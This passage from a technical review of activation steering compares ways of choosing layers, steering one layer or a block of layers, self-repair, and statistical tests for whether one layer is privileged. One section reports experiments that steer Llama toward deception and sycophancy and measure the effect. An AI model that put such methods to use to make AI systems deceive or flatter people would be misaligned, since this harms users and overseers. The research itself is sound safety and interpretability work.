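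The clearest evidence that the best depth varies with the concept comes from Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* They score a layer by prompt-boundary alignment, the average cosine between all pairs of displacements at the last token of the prompt:

alignment(ℓ) = average of cos(δᵢ, δⱼ) over all pairs i ≠ j.

Each concept had 500 displacements, from five pairs of opposite instructions and 100 questions. The steering vectors themselves came from activations averaged over the response, because vectors made that way steered better. In a sweep of every fifth layer at three strengths, steering worked best at different layers for different concepts, and layers with high alignment were more often effective.

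This sweep is too coarse to show whether those peaks are sharp or just the highest points of plateaus, but Robertson and colleagues also examined how results vary with layer and coefficient together. For some concepts, many nearby combinations work about equally well, while for others, a small change in either layer or coefficient makes the results much worse. So whether the neighbours of a good layer also work may depend on the concept, even within one model.

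Searching only the 15 layers shortlisted by alignment took 39.8% fewer trials, averaged over three model families, to reach 95% of the best result found. This is good evidence that alignment finds the right region, but it gives no reason to favour one shortlisted layer over another.

### Why the studies disagree

Model size is the least convincing explanation. The two models in which the middle layer failed have 1 and 2 billion parameters, but Hundia and colleagues also found gaps between layers of 24 percentage points in a 9-billion-parameter model and 32 points in an 8-billion-parameter one. The correlation between A and steering effect across layers also holds in Llama 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B, ranging from 0.66 to 0.93. In TopoSteer's results, the choice of layer seems to make little difference in the larger Qwen models, but these models also hardly responded to steering. Their already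 high scores only partly explain this, because Qwen 32B gave the target answer on religion only 60.8% of the time without steering, and no single layer that any method chose raised this above 63.2%.

Steering strength better explains those flat results. Raj steered Qwen2.5 7B on other behaviours with coefficients of up to 2, so the model does respond to such vectors. Nguyen and colleagues also report results for a method that tests layers on labelled questions and then picks layers separately for each new question. In Qwen 7B, it averaged 89.0% over runs with one, two or three steered layers, against 85.9% for TopoSteer. Some of that advantage must come from choosing layers for each question, but it suggests that the candidate layers for the geometric scores were not all equally good.

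A fixed coefficient can exaggerate differences between layers as well as hide them, as it may have done at layers 22 and 23 of Qwen 3B. It may also explain why separability (D) did so poorly in that study. D ranks layers much as d′ does, but used by itself it beat the random layer in only two of the five models. Hundia and colleagues tuned the strength at every layer and had much better results with d′. The behaviours and models also differed, so strength is only the most plausible explanation. It can't explain the gaps in their hallucination results, which remained after tuning, although they tried only five strengths, a coarse grid.

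Single-token answers help to explain which layers work. The argument for A assumes that little processing happens between the injected vector and the model's output step. This is reasonable near the end of the network when the target is one word, but it could lead to a poor choice of layer when the target is a quality of a whole passage. In Qwen2.5-Omni, for instance, the logit lens ranked the emotion's name highly only in layers after the best ones for steering.

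The same point casts doubt on the largest gain in TopoSteer's results. In Qwen 3B, the variant that counts only directions chose layer 35, the last one, for all six traits, and gained 7.5 points. If the vector is added after that layer, it shifts the score of "Yes" relative to "No" by roughly the same amount for every question. The training pairs are split evenly between the two answers. If the test questions are too, a constant shift can raise the average only by correcting a general bias towards one of the words. The model would then score higher on conscientiousness without being usefully steered towards it.

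Results vary most with the concept being steered. In one paper, steering facts with one-word answers required late layers in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, but steering refusal worked from the middle layer in a 1-billion-parameter Llama. The layer with the highest d′ underperformed on hallucination in all three models that Hundia and colleagues tested. But their free-text results show that a concept's sensitivity to the layer isn't fixed, since changing the activations used to compute the vector removed a large gap.

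### Whether conflicting predictors imply a plateau

Robertson and colleagues favour layers where the displacements point the same way. The directions-only version of TopoSteer does nearly the reverse. For two vectors u and w of length 1,

‖u − w‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, w),

so the lines in the tree get longer as the directions diverge. (The two scores are not exact opposites, because TopoSteer standardises the activations and adds up only the lines in the tree.) Both papers report success. It is tempting to conclude that a wide range of layers must work, since two nearly opposite rules both find good ones.

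That conclusion would hold only if the rules chose different layers for the same model and behaviour, and both layers steered about as well as the best one. Most of the published comparisons fail one of these conditions. In Llama 3B, LayerNavigator and TopoSteer have identical scores for four of the six traits, almost certainly because they selected the same layer. They can do so even though their formulas move in opposite directions when only the spread of the examples changes, because real layers differ in many ways at once. In Qwen 3B the methods did choose different layers, but their results differed by as much as 17 points on conscientiousness. In Qwen 7B and 32B their results were nearly equal, but neither method steered the model much.

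If a study tries enough scores, one will usually point to a good layer by chance. Nguyen and colleagues tried dozens of topological scores, with several distance measures and up to five steered layers, and picked the best combination for each model and trait after seeing the results. These combinations matched or beat LayerNavigator in 29 of 30 cases, by four points on average, but no single score was best in every case. Nguyen and colleagues rightly present these results as an upper bound.

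## Steering one layer compared with steering several adjacent layers

Researchers can steer several neighbouring layers at once instead of choosing one. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) injected a separate vector at each of five adjacent layers in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to steer deception, sycophancy and high-stakes awareness (recognising that a situation could have serious consequences). They chose this method because steering one layer at a time had produced effects spread across neighbouring layers. But five injections also change the model's activations more than one does, which makes it difficult to tell what each layer contributes.

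### The normalised indirect effect

Their main measure, the normalised indirect effect (NIE), comes from earlier work by Marks and Tegmark. It measures whether steering changes the model's judgement of a text. The prompt contains two worked examples, a transcript, and a question such as whether the assistant in the transcript was being deceptive. Bajwa and Poesio add the vector only at the transcript's tokens, then read the model's answer at the end of the prompt:

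PD = P(YES) − P(NO).

They average PD over transcripts without the behaviour (PD⁻), over transcripts with it (PD⁺), and over the transcripts without it again under steering (PD\*). Then

NIE = (PD\* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻).

Suppose honest transcripts average −0.6, deceptive ones 0.2, and steered honest ones −0.2. Steering raised the honest average by 0.4, and the gap between honest and deceptive transcripts is 0.8, so the NIE is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. This means steering moved the model's judgement of honest transcripts halfway towards its judgement of deceptive ones. An NIE of 0 means no change, and values above 1 are possible.

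A large NIE can correspond to a modest change in PD if the unsteered model hardly distinguishes the two kinds of transcript. In one high-stakes test, the NIE ranged from −4.30 to 1.57, a span of 5.87. PD must lie between −1 and 1, so one unit of NIE in that test corresponds to a change of at most 2/5.87 ≈ 0.34 in PD.

### A window of five layers

At each of the 32 layers, Bajwa and Poesio made a difference-in-means vector and injected it with a coefficient of 1. At this strength, the vector moves the average activation without the behaviour exactly onto the average with it, a distance they call one class gap. They then added up the NIEs in every run of five adjacent layers and steered the run with the largest total:

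| Behaviour | Best layer for the probe | Steered layers |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11 to 15 |
| High-stakes awareness | 20 | 6 to 10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6 to 10 |

For two of the behaviours, the window ends nine or ten layers before the probe's best layer, which agrees with the emotion results. The match for deception is weaker evidence, because the probe is almost perfect at every layer from 11 to 20.

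Bajwa and Poesio plot the single-layer NIEs but don't state how close neighbouring layers must be to count as equal. They also fixed the window at five layers, so its width doesn't show how many layers work. The window's total NIE doesn't show this either, because five layers with an NIE of 0.2 each add up to 1.0, and so do one layer with 0.8 and four with 0.05 each.

An effective layer count distinguishes these cases. One standard formula, the participation ratio, is

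N = (Σ e(ℓ))² / Σ e(ℓ)²,

where e(ℓ) is the effect of steering layer ℓ alone and no effect is negative. The five equal layers give 1/0.20 = 5, and the uneven ones give 1/0.65 ≈ 1.5. For a real example, take the vectors trained separately at each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and let e(ℓ) be the gain on the three larger tests. The count is 27.1 out of 28, even though layers 23 and 24 did badly. The formula is therefore good at showing that an effect is widespread, but it is too insensitive to detect a small advantage at one layer. It also ignores the order of the layers, so the ones that contribute need not be adjacent.

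Where the window falls probably depends on the test. For sycophancy in the same model, Raj used two-option questions and selected layer 16, well after layers 6 to 10. The NIE test steers only the transcript, so attention in later layers has to carry the change to the end of the prompt, where the model answers. This favours steering at early layers, for the same reason that ROME failed at the last layer of GPT-J.

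That dependence also affects their other test, in which the model wrote its own replies and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them from 1 to 10. In this test they steered every token, but used the layers they had chosen by steering only transcripts. On real conversations, the high-stakes vectors raised the NIE to 1.34 at the highest coefficient, while the judged score rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. Layers that are good for changing how the model judges a text may be poor for changing what it writes, and Bajwa and Poesio did not run a layer sweep for the writing test.

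### Five injections push harder than one

Steering layers 11 to 15 with a coefficient of 1 adds one class gap at each of the five layers. The residual stream carries each vector forward, so much of the vector added at layer 11 may still be present at layer 15. If the five vectors have the same length and direction and nothing removes them, the total shift is five class gaps. If they are instead all at right angles to one another, the total is √5 ≈ 2.2 gaps. Difference-in-means vectors at neighbouring layers usually point in similar directions, so five is the better guess unless the layers cancel part of the shift.

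Comparing the block with a single layer at the same coefficient therefore mixes up the number of layers with the total strength. Dividing the block's effect by five doesn't solve the problem, because effects are not proportional to strength. These are the block's NIEs for difference-in-means vectors on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data:

| Behaviour | Coefficient 0.5 | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 2 |
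|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.14 | 0.30 | 1.53 |
| High-stakes awareness | 1.32 | 1.54 | 1.57 |
| Sycophancy | 0.19 | −0.53 | 0.68 |

Raising the coefficient from 1 to 2 multiplies the effect by five for deception. The same increase adds almost nothing for high-stakes awareness, probably because the model's answer is already close to its limit.

For sycophancy, Bajwa and Poesio chose layers 6 to 10 because they had the largest total NIE when steered one at a time with a coefficient of 1. Steering them together with the same coefficient gave a negative NIE, so the separate effects evidently did not add up. At that strength, the judge's score for sycophancy in the model's replies rose from 1.08 to 9.71, but coherence fell from 8.58 to 2.88. With a coefficient of 0.5, the replies stayed coherent but were no more sycophantic than before steering. A block of layers may need to be tested at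 more closely spaced strengths than a single layer, because each step in the coefficient changes five injections at once.

A fair comparison would match the total strength, for example by steering five layers with a coefficient of 0.2 and one layer with a coefficient of 1. Bajwa and Poesio tested layers one at a time with a coefficient of 1, but the smallest positive coefficient they report for the five-layer block is 0.5, a total of 2.5 class gaps, so no pair of their experiments is matched. The four-layer emotion steering wasn't matched either. It used four times as many injections as steering layer 18 alone and had 3.6 times the effect.

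Comparing single-layer and multi-layer steering at equal side effects is often better than comparing them at equal vector length, because later layers may amplify one vector and cancel another of the same length. The researcher raises the strength of each method until both reduce the text's coherence, or the model's accuracy on unrelated questions, by the same amount, and then compares the steering effects. If steering several adjacent layers then has the larger effect, total strength alone is less likely to explain the difference.

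### Ranges and single layers in image generation

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, compared single layers with ranges more directly. They steered three models that generate both text and images one token at a time: UniAR (36 layers), Emu3.5 (64) and Liquid (28). They used vectors for eight concepts, such as emotion, age and size. For each model, they tried one early, one middle and one late layer, a range of four adjacent layers around each of these (eight in Emu3.5), and all layers together.

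Zeng and colleagues report that steering a range of adjacent layers has a stronger effect than steering a single layer. But they scaled every vector to length 1 and used the same set of strengths for all seven configurations, so the total steering strength applied to a range was up to four times that applied to a single layer, or eight times in Emu3.5.

They had also chosen those strengths by testing the middle range, increasing them until its outputs broke down. In UniAR, the strengths for text ran from −100 to 100, so the four-layer range could receive a total push of 400, while a single layer could receive at most 100. Averaged over the three models, steering text in the middle range worked best at about 0.4 of the maximum strength. In UniAR that would be a total of 160, more than any single layer received. The single layers may have scored lower because the test ended before they reached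 their best strength.

Steering all layers had the opposite problem. It used 36 injections at strengths suited to four, so the total strength could reach 3,600, and poor results would not show that steering many layers is a bad idea. This problem is less likely to affect the paper's main finding, that vectors made from text can steer images and vectors made from images can steer text, because that finding comes from comparing the two kinds of vector at the same layers.

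Zeng and colleagues could test the explanation by extending the single-layer runs to four times the strength and plotting all the scores against total strength. If the curves overlapped, the number of layers would not matter much.

### Self-repair

*Stories in Space* has better evidence that steering a range of layers can do something that steering a single layer cannot. It used the same Llama model as Bajwa and Poesio. The model read short stories and rated them from 0 to 10 for happiness, sadness and other emotions. When the researchers injected the happiness probe's weights at layer 8 alone, probes at later layers showed the change fading, and the ratings did not move. When they injected the weights at every layer from 7 to 14, the change lasted until the output.

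They attribute the loss to self-repair. A simple model shows how repeated injection could overcome it. Suppose each layer keeps a fraction r of whatever shift it receives, and compare the size of the shift at the fifth layer of a block, just after the last injection:

| Fraction kept by each layer | One injection, at the first layer | Five injections | One injection, at the fifth layer |
|---|---|---|---|
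| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 4.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 1.94 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.002 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

When self-repair is strong, meaning that later layers undo much of a steering change, steering a block of adjacent layers works far better than steering only its first layer, but not much better than steering only its last. *Stories in Space* steers layers 7 to 14, but follows a single injection only near the start of that range. The advantage of steering the whole block might therefore come mostly from layer 14, where fewer layers remain to undo the change.

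The simple model cannot be the whole explanation. If every layer kept half of the shift, the block's effect would also shrink by a factor of about a thousand over the next ten layers and would not reach the output of a 32-layer model. Either the layers after 14 correct this vector much less, or the layers inside the range convert the shift into some other change that lasts. The paper doesn't report a single injection at layer 14, or one at layer 8 with eight times the strength, either of which would help to tell these explanations apart.

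The evidence for self-repair also depends on what the later probes measure. Each probe reads along its own direction, so its reading can fall either because the layers have cancelled the vector or because the vector is still there but no longer points in that direction. Measuring the length of the shift would distinguish the two. Either way, the unchanged ratings show that the single injection failed.

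Difference-in-means vectors injected at a single layer did change the ratings, so the layer did not cause the failure. If self-repair is the cause, it acts much more strongly on some directions than on others. An invented example shows why a probe's weights might be a poor choice for steering. Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream equals happiness plus some unrelated quantity, and another equals the unrelated quantity alone. A good probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first. The difference in means lies entirely along the first coordinate, because the unrelated quantity averages out. Steering with the probe's weights raises the first coordinate and lowers the second, a combination that may rarely occur in real text. Later layers might be unaffected by half of that change, or might correct it.

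Steering more layers doesn't reliably make such vectors effective. In Bajwa and Poesio's five-layer blocks, vectors from logistic regression (a common way to train a linear probe) reached an NIE of only 0.13 for deception and 0.07 for sycophancy at a coefficient of 2, on the same examples as in the table above. For high-stakes awareness they reached 1.39. The two low scores may partly reflect weaker steering. Scaling a probe's weights can move one average exactly onto the other only if the weights lie along the difference in means. If the researchers matched only the position along the probe's direction, a vector with a cosine of 0.3 to the difference in means would be 30% as long as that difference.

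### Deleting and swapping layers

An older way to compare neighbouring layers is to delete a layer, or swap two adjacent ones, and measure how much the model's performance falls. Meng et al. and Hase et al. drew opposite conclusions from a 2021 study of this kind on BERT.

Small performance losses would fit the residual-stream argument. Let F₁ and F₂ be what two adjacent layers add to the stream when both receive the same input, and J₁ and J₂ their Jacobians. To first order, the two orders give

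normal: h + F₁ + F₂ + J₂F₁
swapped: h + F₂ + F₁ + J₁F₂

Swapping two adjacent layers changes only how each responds to the other's output. If the model still works after the swap, the two layers do not depend much on each other's output, at least for the task in question. This does not show that they respond alike to a steering vector, because two layers could do unrelated jobs and still work in either order.

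Deleting the first layer removes both F₁ and J₂F₁, the next layer's response to F₁. Patrawala and colleagues found more recently that adjacent layers often correct each other. If the second layer normally cancels 20% of the first layer's output, deleting the first layer removes a net 80% of that output. A small loss of performance may therefore mean that the deleted layer did little, or that the next layer was already cancelling part of its output.

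### Dividing one push between several layers

Could spreading a push over several layers have an advantage even at the same total strength? Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, provide a useful way to think about this. They start from adapters, which are small trained changes to a model's weights, and turn each into steering vectors. If s is the strength of the adapter and x the input, a layer's output is approximately

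h′(x, s) ≈ h(x) + s · ∂h′/∂s,

with the derivative taken at s = 0. The derivative depends on x, so they average it over many samples to get one fixed vector. They can do this at any layer that has an adapter. They also prove a bound on the error which, for a fixed amount of curvature, grows with the square of s, as in the earlier first-order formulas.

The same reasoning suggests that five small pushes should cause less distortion than one large one, but the residual stream accumulates them. Suppose nothing cancels the pushes, and every layer adds an error equal to the square of the total shift it receives. Over five layers, the errors are:

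- one full push before the first layer: 5 × 1² = 5
- a fifth of the push before each layer: 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.6² + 0.8² + 1² = 2.2
- one full push before the fifth layer: 1² = 1

Splitting a steering vector across a block of adjacent layers causes less distortion than adding all of it at the first layer, but more than adding all of it at the last. Layers after the block receive the same shift in all three cases. Adding the whole vector at the last layer is not always better, since the earlier layers may process it in useful ways. But showing that a block works better than its first layer alone is weaker evidence for splitting the vector than showing that it works better than any single layer in the block.

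Kunda and colleagues' formula also helps to explain why steering with difference-in-means vectors at a block of layers has such a strong effect. If x is the layer's input, holding it fixed limits the derivative to the change made by that layer's adapter. Adding these local changes at every layer approximates the effect of the full set of adapters. But a difference in means at layer 15 already includes everything that layers 11 to 14 contributed to the difference between the two sets of examples, so injecting the full difference at all five layers counts much of it several times. To move the residual stream by about one class gap in total, a researcher would inject the full vector at layer 11 and, at each later layer, add only the part of that layer's difference that the model had not already produced in response to the earlier injections.

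### What a working block reveals about its layers

Steering a block of adjacent layers can succeed because each layer would work alone, because one layer produces nearly all of the effect, or because only the combined change is strong enough to persist through later layers. In the reinforcement-learning experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, seven middle layers were each good enough alone. The probe weights in *Stories in Space* may work only when several layers are combined. Bajwa and Poesio describe a spread-out effect, which suggests that several layers are useful, but without matched strengths it is unclear whether the block works better than its best single layer.

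Leaving one layer at a time out of the steered block would not fully settle which layers can steer the model on their own. If five layers contribute equally and the block is already near its maximum effect, leaving one out may make no difference, even if that layer would steer well alone.

Successfully steering several adjacent layers together also doesn't show that the same vector works at each of them. Bajwa and Poesio made a new vector for each layer, whereas Marks and Tegmark injected one vector at all the layers they steered. Using one vector comes closer to testing whether it transfers between layers, but the steering could still succeed if the vector worked at only one of them.

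One control from Zeng and colleagues suggests that a transferred vector need not match the local one closely. They steered text at a middle range of layers with the average of a text vector and a random vector of the same length. If the two have equal weight, their average has a cosine of about 0.71 with the text vector. The averaged vector scored 0.50 across strengths from −60 to 60, compared with 0.56 for the original. In the earlier example, where each layer's response is 0.3 times the length of the vector, the cosine falls to 0.71 after about eight layers. However, real rotation between layers is not random, and a vector that keeps most of its effect may still lose the part that a particular behaviour depends on.

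## How to test whether one layer is privileged

A layer is privileged if it beats its neighbours by a stated margin when each layer has its own best vector and strength. Most studies so far have made part of this comparison, but none has made all of it. The steps below are in the order a researcher would take them. The order matters because someone who has already seen the results can pick a margin, dataset or set of neighbours that makes their favourite layer look special.

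### Fix the outcome and the margin

The test should use a single outcome score that reflects how people will use the steering. Two-option questions are a poor choice if the aim is to change free text, since Raj's hallucination vectors steered the model's choice between options but not its free-text answers.

The margin is the smallest lead that would matter in practice. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, calls this the smallest effect size of interest and recommends setting the limits before running the test. *Look Before You Steer* has a good example of how to choose a margin. It counted a direction as effective only if it raised the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points, because rewording the prompts alone moved the rate by 3 or 4 points. That threshold was for whether steering worked at all, but the same reasoning applies to comparing layers. If rewording the prompts changes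 the refusal rate more than moving to the next layer does, the layer is not special in any useful sense.

The examples below use a margin of 5 points, which is a small part of a 40-point steering effect but most of a 6-point one. For weak effects, it may be better to set the margin as a share of the candidate layer's gain.

### Sweep every layer near the candidate

A coarse sweep can find the right region, but the researcher then needs to compare the candidate layer with at least the nearest three or four layers on each side. Raj's nine-layer window is about the right size. If the best layer is at the edge of the window, the researcher should extend the window.

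Comparing a layer with only one adjacent layer can mislead. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, steering at layer 25 scores ten points higher than steering at layer 24, but only because layers 23 and 24 perform unusually badly.

### Tune the strength under one limit on side effects

At each layer, the researcher tries the same range of relative strengths, discards those that do too much damage, and keeps the one with the best score on the selection questions. Raj's limit on lost accuracy in general benchmarks would work well here, although Raj applied it only after choosing the layer. With L as a lower confidence bound for the change in accuracy on a benchmark, the rule allows a strength α if

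smallest L(α) across the benchmarks ≥ −ε,

where ε is the largest acceptable loss. Applying the same rule at every layer would compare layers at equal cost.

The benchmarks need enough questions to keep sampling noise small relative to the limit. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions but does no harm on average. The standard error is √(0.05/1,500) ≈ 0.6 points, so the lower bound will typically be about one point below zero, and a limit of 1 point would reject this harmless vector about half the time. With that limit, Raj's rule chose no steering in 32 of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. Raj acknowledges that the limit is sensitive to this kind of noise.

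A limit also protects only what the benchmarks measure. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell by about 10 points on average at strengths that met Raj's 3-point limit, though each result came from only 64 questions. Steering at two different layers can meet the same limit but damage other abilities by different amounts, so it is worth adding at least one test that wasn't used to choose the strength.

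If the best strength at some layer is the highest one tried, the range of strengths is too narrow. *Look Before You Steer* found this problem with directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features. In Gemma 2 9B, 46% of the directions at layer 36 never reached the 10-point threshold, compared with 3% at layer 20. But strong steering in the opposite direction changed refusal at layer 36, so the paper concludes that steering there needed a higher strength than the experiment allowed.

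### Test transferred and re-made vectors

The researcher next tests both the candidate layer's vector, moved unchanged to each neighbouring layer, and a vector re-made at each neighbour. With nine layers, including the candidate, there are nine re-made vectors and eight transfers, so testing each at eight strengths takes 136 runs. The strength needs to be tuned separately for the transfers, because a strength that suits a vector at one layer may not suit it at another.

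All the vectors should come from the same examples and token positions. When Ye and colleagues varied only the examples and positions, average success ranged from 19.8% to 47.6%, a gap large enough to hide a real difference between neighbouring layers or create a false one.

A stricter test would also train a vector at each layer, because a difference in means may not be the best vector for its layer.

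### Add random directions at every layer

The comparison needs a random-direction control at every layer, because some layers are more sensitive than others to any disturbance. Subtracting the average effect of the random directions at each layer before comparing layers removes most of this difference in sensitivity.

Vectors of equal length can disturb the model by different amounts, so it is better to match how much they disturb it on unrelated prompts, as Raj's stricter control does.

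The number of random vectors limits how strong the evidence can be. If k of K random vectors do at least as well as the real one, the usual p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (K + 1).

With 20 random vectors, as in Raj's experiment, p cannot be lower than 1/21 ≈ 0.048. Keeping the overall risk of a false positive at 5% across nine layers means counting a layer as significant only if p ≤ 0.05/9, which requires at least 179 random vectors per layer.

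### How choosing the best layer inflates its score

The layer that wins a sweep usually looks better than it is. Suppose a researcher tests 22 layers that all have a true accuracy of 0.80, with 50 questions for each. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/50) ≈ 0.057. The highest of 22 independent values from a normal distribution is on average 1.91 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected score of the winner is

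0.80 + 1.91 × 0.057 ≈ 0.91.

(The exact binomial calculation gives 0.90.)

Real sweeps use the same questions at every layer, so the errors are correlated. An easy set of questions raises all the scores together and doesn't help any one layer to win. If the correlation is 0.7, the part of the error that differs between layers is √(1 − 0.7) ≈ 0.55 times as large as the whole, and the expected score of the winner is

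0.80 + 1.91 × 0.55 × 0.057 ≈ 0.86.

The profile would then show a six-point peak even though all the layers are equally good. Trying several strengths makes this false peak higher. With five equally good strengths at each layer and independent errors, the best of the 110 results would be about 0.93 on average.

Hundia and colleagues ran a search of this size but computed their published scores on separate questions, so the scores don't have this bias. But 50 selection questions are too few to reliably identify the best of 22 layers, so a different layer may be better than the one they chose.

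Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) point out in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that it is worst when many candidates score close to the winner, as layers on a plateau do. Their correction gives the winner's score a wider confidence interval when other candidates are close, and almost the ordinary interval when the winner is far ahead.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) describes another correction, by Andrews and others, that calculates the interval on the condition that this particular candidate won. If the leading candidates are close, the interval can be infinitely long, so they also proposed a version that limits its length. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) corrects for the bias by adding randomness to the selection.

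These methods are most useful when no more data is available. They mainly estimate how well the chosen layer performs, whereas testing whether it is privileged requires measuring how much better it is than its neighbours. If the researcher can write or set aside more questions, it is simpler to choose the layer on one set and compare it with its neighbours on another. Raj used a second set in a similar way, but tested only the chosen layer on it.

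### Compare the neighbours on new questions

Before looking at the new questions, the researcher fixes the candidate layer, the vectors and the strength at every layer. Each layer then answers all the new questions, which allows a paired comparison. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this whenever two models answer the same test, and the method is the same for two layers. If d is the score at layer 13 minus the score at layer 14 on the same question, the standard error of the average difference over n questions is

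SE = √(variance of d / n).

When each answer is either right or wrong, the variance of d is the share of questions on which the layers disagree, minus the square of the difference in accuracy. Two layers that are each right 80% of the time and disagree on 10% of questions have a correlation of about 0.7, the value used above. With 50 questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 4.5 points, but it would be 8 points if the researcher ignored the pairing.

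The candidate layer counts as privileged only if the lower end of the 90% interval for its lead over each neighbour is above 5 points. Because the candidate must pass every one of these tests, they need no correction for multiple comparisons. If the true lead over a neighbour is 10 points and the two layers disagree on 15% of questions, about 350 questions would give an 80% chance of passing that test. An 80% chance of passing against all the neighbours would take more questions.

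Free-text answers add another source of noise, because the model may answer the same question differently each time. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers to each question instead of one cuts the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. For two-option questions, using the model's probability for each option, as Raj did, avoids this noise.

Miller advises against making the model's answers less random just to reduce noise, because this changes what the test measures. It can also change how the layers compare, as it did for the mathematics vectors at Qwen's last two layers.

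### Why "no significant difference" does not show a plateau

If a test finds no significant difference between two layers, either the difference is too small to matter or the test had too little data to detect it. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls treating such results as proof of "no difference" one of the most widespread errors in the scientific literature. Claiming a plateau requires positive evidence that the layers differ by less than the margin.

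An equivalence test provides this evidence with two one-sided tests, one for whether layer 13 is ahead by 5 points or more and one for whether it is behind by that much. We can rule out both at the 5% level when the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and 5.

Here are three invented experiments in which layer 13 is 2 points ahead and the layers disagree on 10% of questions:

| Questions | Right only at layer 13 | Right only at layer 14 | 90% interval for the lead | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
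|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 4 | −3.2 to 7.2 | No | Not shown |
| 400 | 24 | 16 | −0.6 to 4.6 | No | Yes |
| 1,600 | 96 | 64 | 0.7 to 3.3 | Yes | Yes |

Neither of the two smaller experiments finds a significant difference between the layers, but only the one with 400 questions shows that they are equivalent. In the largest experiment, layer 13 is significantly better, but its lead is too small to matter. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a psychology study of whether repeating opinions makes them seem truer, interprets results that are both significant and equivalent the same way.

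The number of questions needed for equivalence follows from the size of the margin. If the layers are truly equal and disagree on 10% of questions, an 80% chance of success takes

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.10 / 0.05² ≈ 343 questions.

The 1.645 comes from testing each side at the 5% level. The 1.282 comes from allowing a 10% chance of failure on each side, for a total of 20%. Fifty questions would not be enough even if the two layers' scores were almost identical, because the 90% interval would extend about 7 points each way.

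The number of questions needed rises quickly as the margin shrinks, reaching about 2,140 for a margin of 2 points. It also rises if the layers are not exactly equal. If one layer truly scores 2 points higher, showing equivalence within 5 points takes nearly 700 questions.

Several layers form a plateau only if every pair of them is equivalent, not just adjacent pairs. Otherwise, a profile that falls by 3 points from each layer to the next could count as flat, even though its first and last layers differ widely. Five layers make ten pairs, and all ten have to pass, so 343 questions would give less than an 80% chance of confirming the plateau.

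### How certain is the position of the peak?

The bootstrap is a common way to put an interval around a peak. The researcher draws a new set of questions at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and finds the best layer on it. After thousands of repetitions, the share in which a given layer came out best seems to give the probability that it is the best layer.

Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, show that counting how often each layer wins across bootstrap resamples is unreliable when layers are tied or nearly tied. Suppose two layers are equally good, but layer 13 happens to lead by one standard error on the original questions. The resamples are drawn from those same questions, so layer 13 wins about 84% of them instead of 50%. Across repeated experiments, its share of wins is equally likely to be any value from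 0 to 100%, so in one experiment out of ten, one of the two layers would win more than 95% of the resamples. Using more questions doesn't fix this, because the chance lead shrinks only as fast as the standard error.

Drawing smaller resamples helps. If there are 300 questions and each resample has only 30, a lead of one standard error becomes √(30/300) ≈ 0.32 standard errors, and layer 13 wins about 62% of the time. But smaller resamples also make small, real leads harder to detect, and the researcher has to choose the resample size. Hall and Miller found that the ordinary bootstrap often identifies the possible ranks correctly, even when it gets their probabilities wrong. Reporting which layers win at least occasionally is therefore safer than treating the share of wins as a probability.

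Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, have a method that still works when layers are tied and answer the same questions. To check whether layer 14 could be the best, the researcher would:

1. Split the questions in half.
2. Use one half to find the best of the other layers.
3. Use the other half to test whether that rival is significantly better than layer 14.
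4. Keep layer 14 as a possible best layer unless the rival is significantly better.

Repeating this for every layer gives a confidence set. With enough questions, each layer that is truly the best, or tied for best, has at least a 95% chance of being in the set. If the set contained layers 11 to 15, we could not tell from the data which of the five is best. Even if it contained only one layer, that layer might be ahead by only half a point, so we would still need the comparison with the 5-point margin to show that it is privileged.

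Zrnic and Fithian also give a confidence set, but it is less suitable for neighbouring layers. It limits the error in each layer's score separately, so it benefits little from testing all the layers on the same questions. In the example with 22 equally good layers and 50 questions, the simplest version at the 95% level would keep every layer within about 35 points of the winner.

### Repeat with new prompts, seeds and vectors

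Everything so far treats the steering vectors as fixed. A different sample of training examples would give slightly different vectors, and perhaps a different best layer. Adding more test questions cannot reduce this uncertainty.

Suppose the true gap between layers 13 and 14 varies from one set of training examples to another with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 343 questions, the standard error from the questions alone is 1.7 points. With a single vector at each layer, the total is

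√(1.7² + 3²) ≈ 3.4 points,

so the 90% interval extends about 5.7 points each way. The test can then never show equivalence within 5 points. Making the vectors from ten separate sets of examples cuts the total to about 2 points. The sets should not overlap, because vectors from overlapping sets would look more consistent than they are. Vectors trained by reinforcement learning also need new random seeds.

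The prompts also need new wordings, but answers to different wordings of the same question are not independent. A researcher who asks 70 questions in five wordings each has 350 answers, but may have little more information than 70 questions would give. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related questions as a group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered errors were three times as large as the ordinary ones.

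### Sufficient or necessary

Successful steering shows that adding a vector at a layer is sufficient to produce the behaviour. It does not show that the model normally needs that direction at that layer. To test whether it does, the researcher takes prompts that normally produce the behaviour and blocks the direction:

h ← h − ((h − μ) · v̂) v̂,

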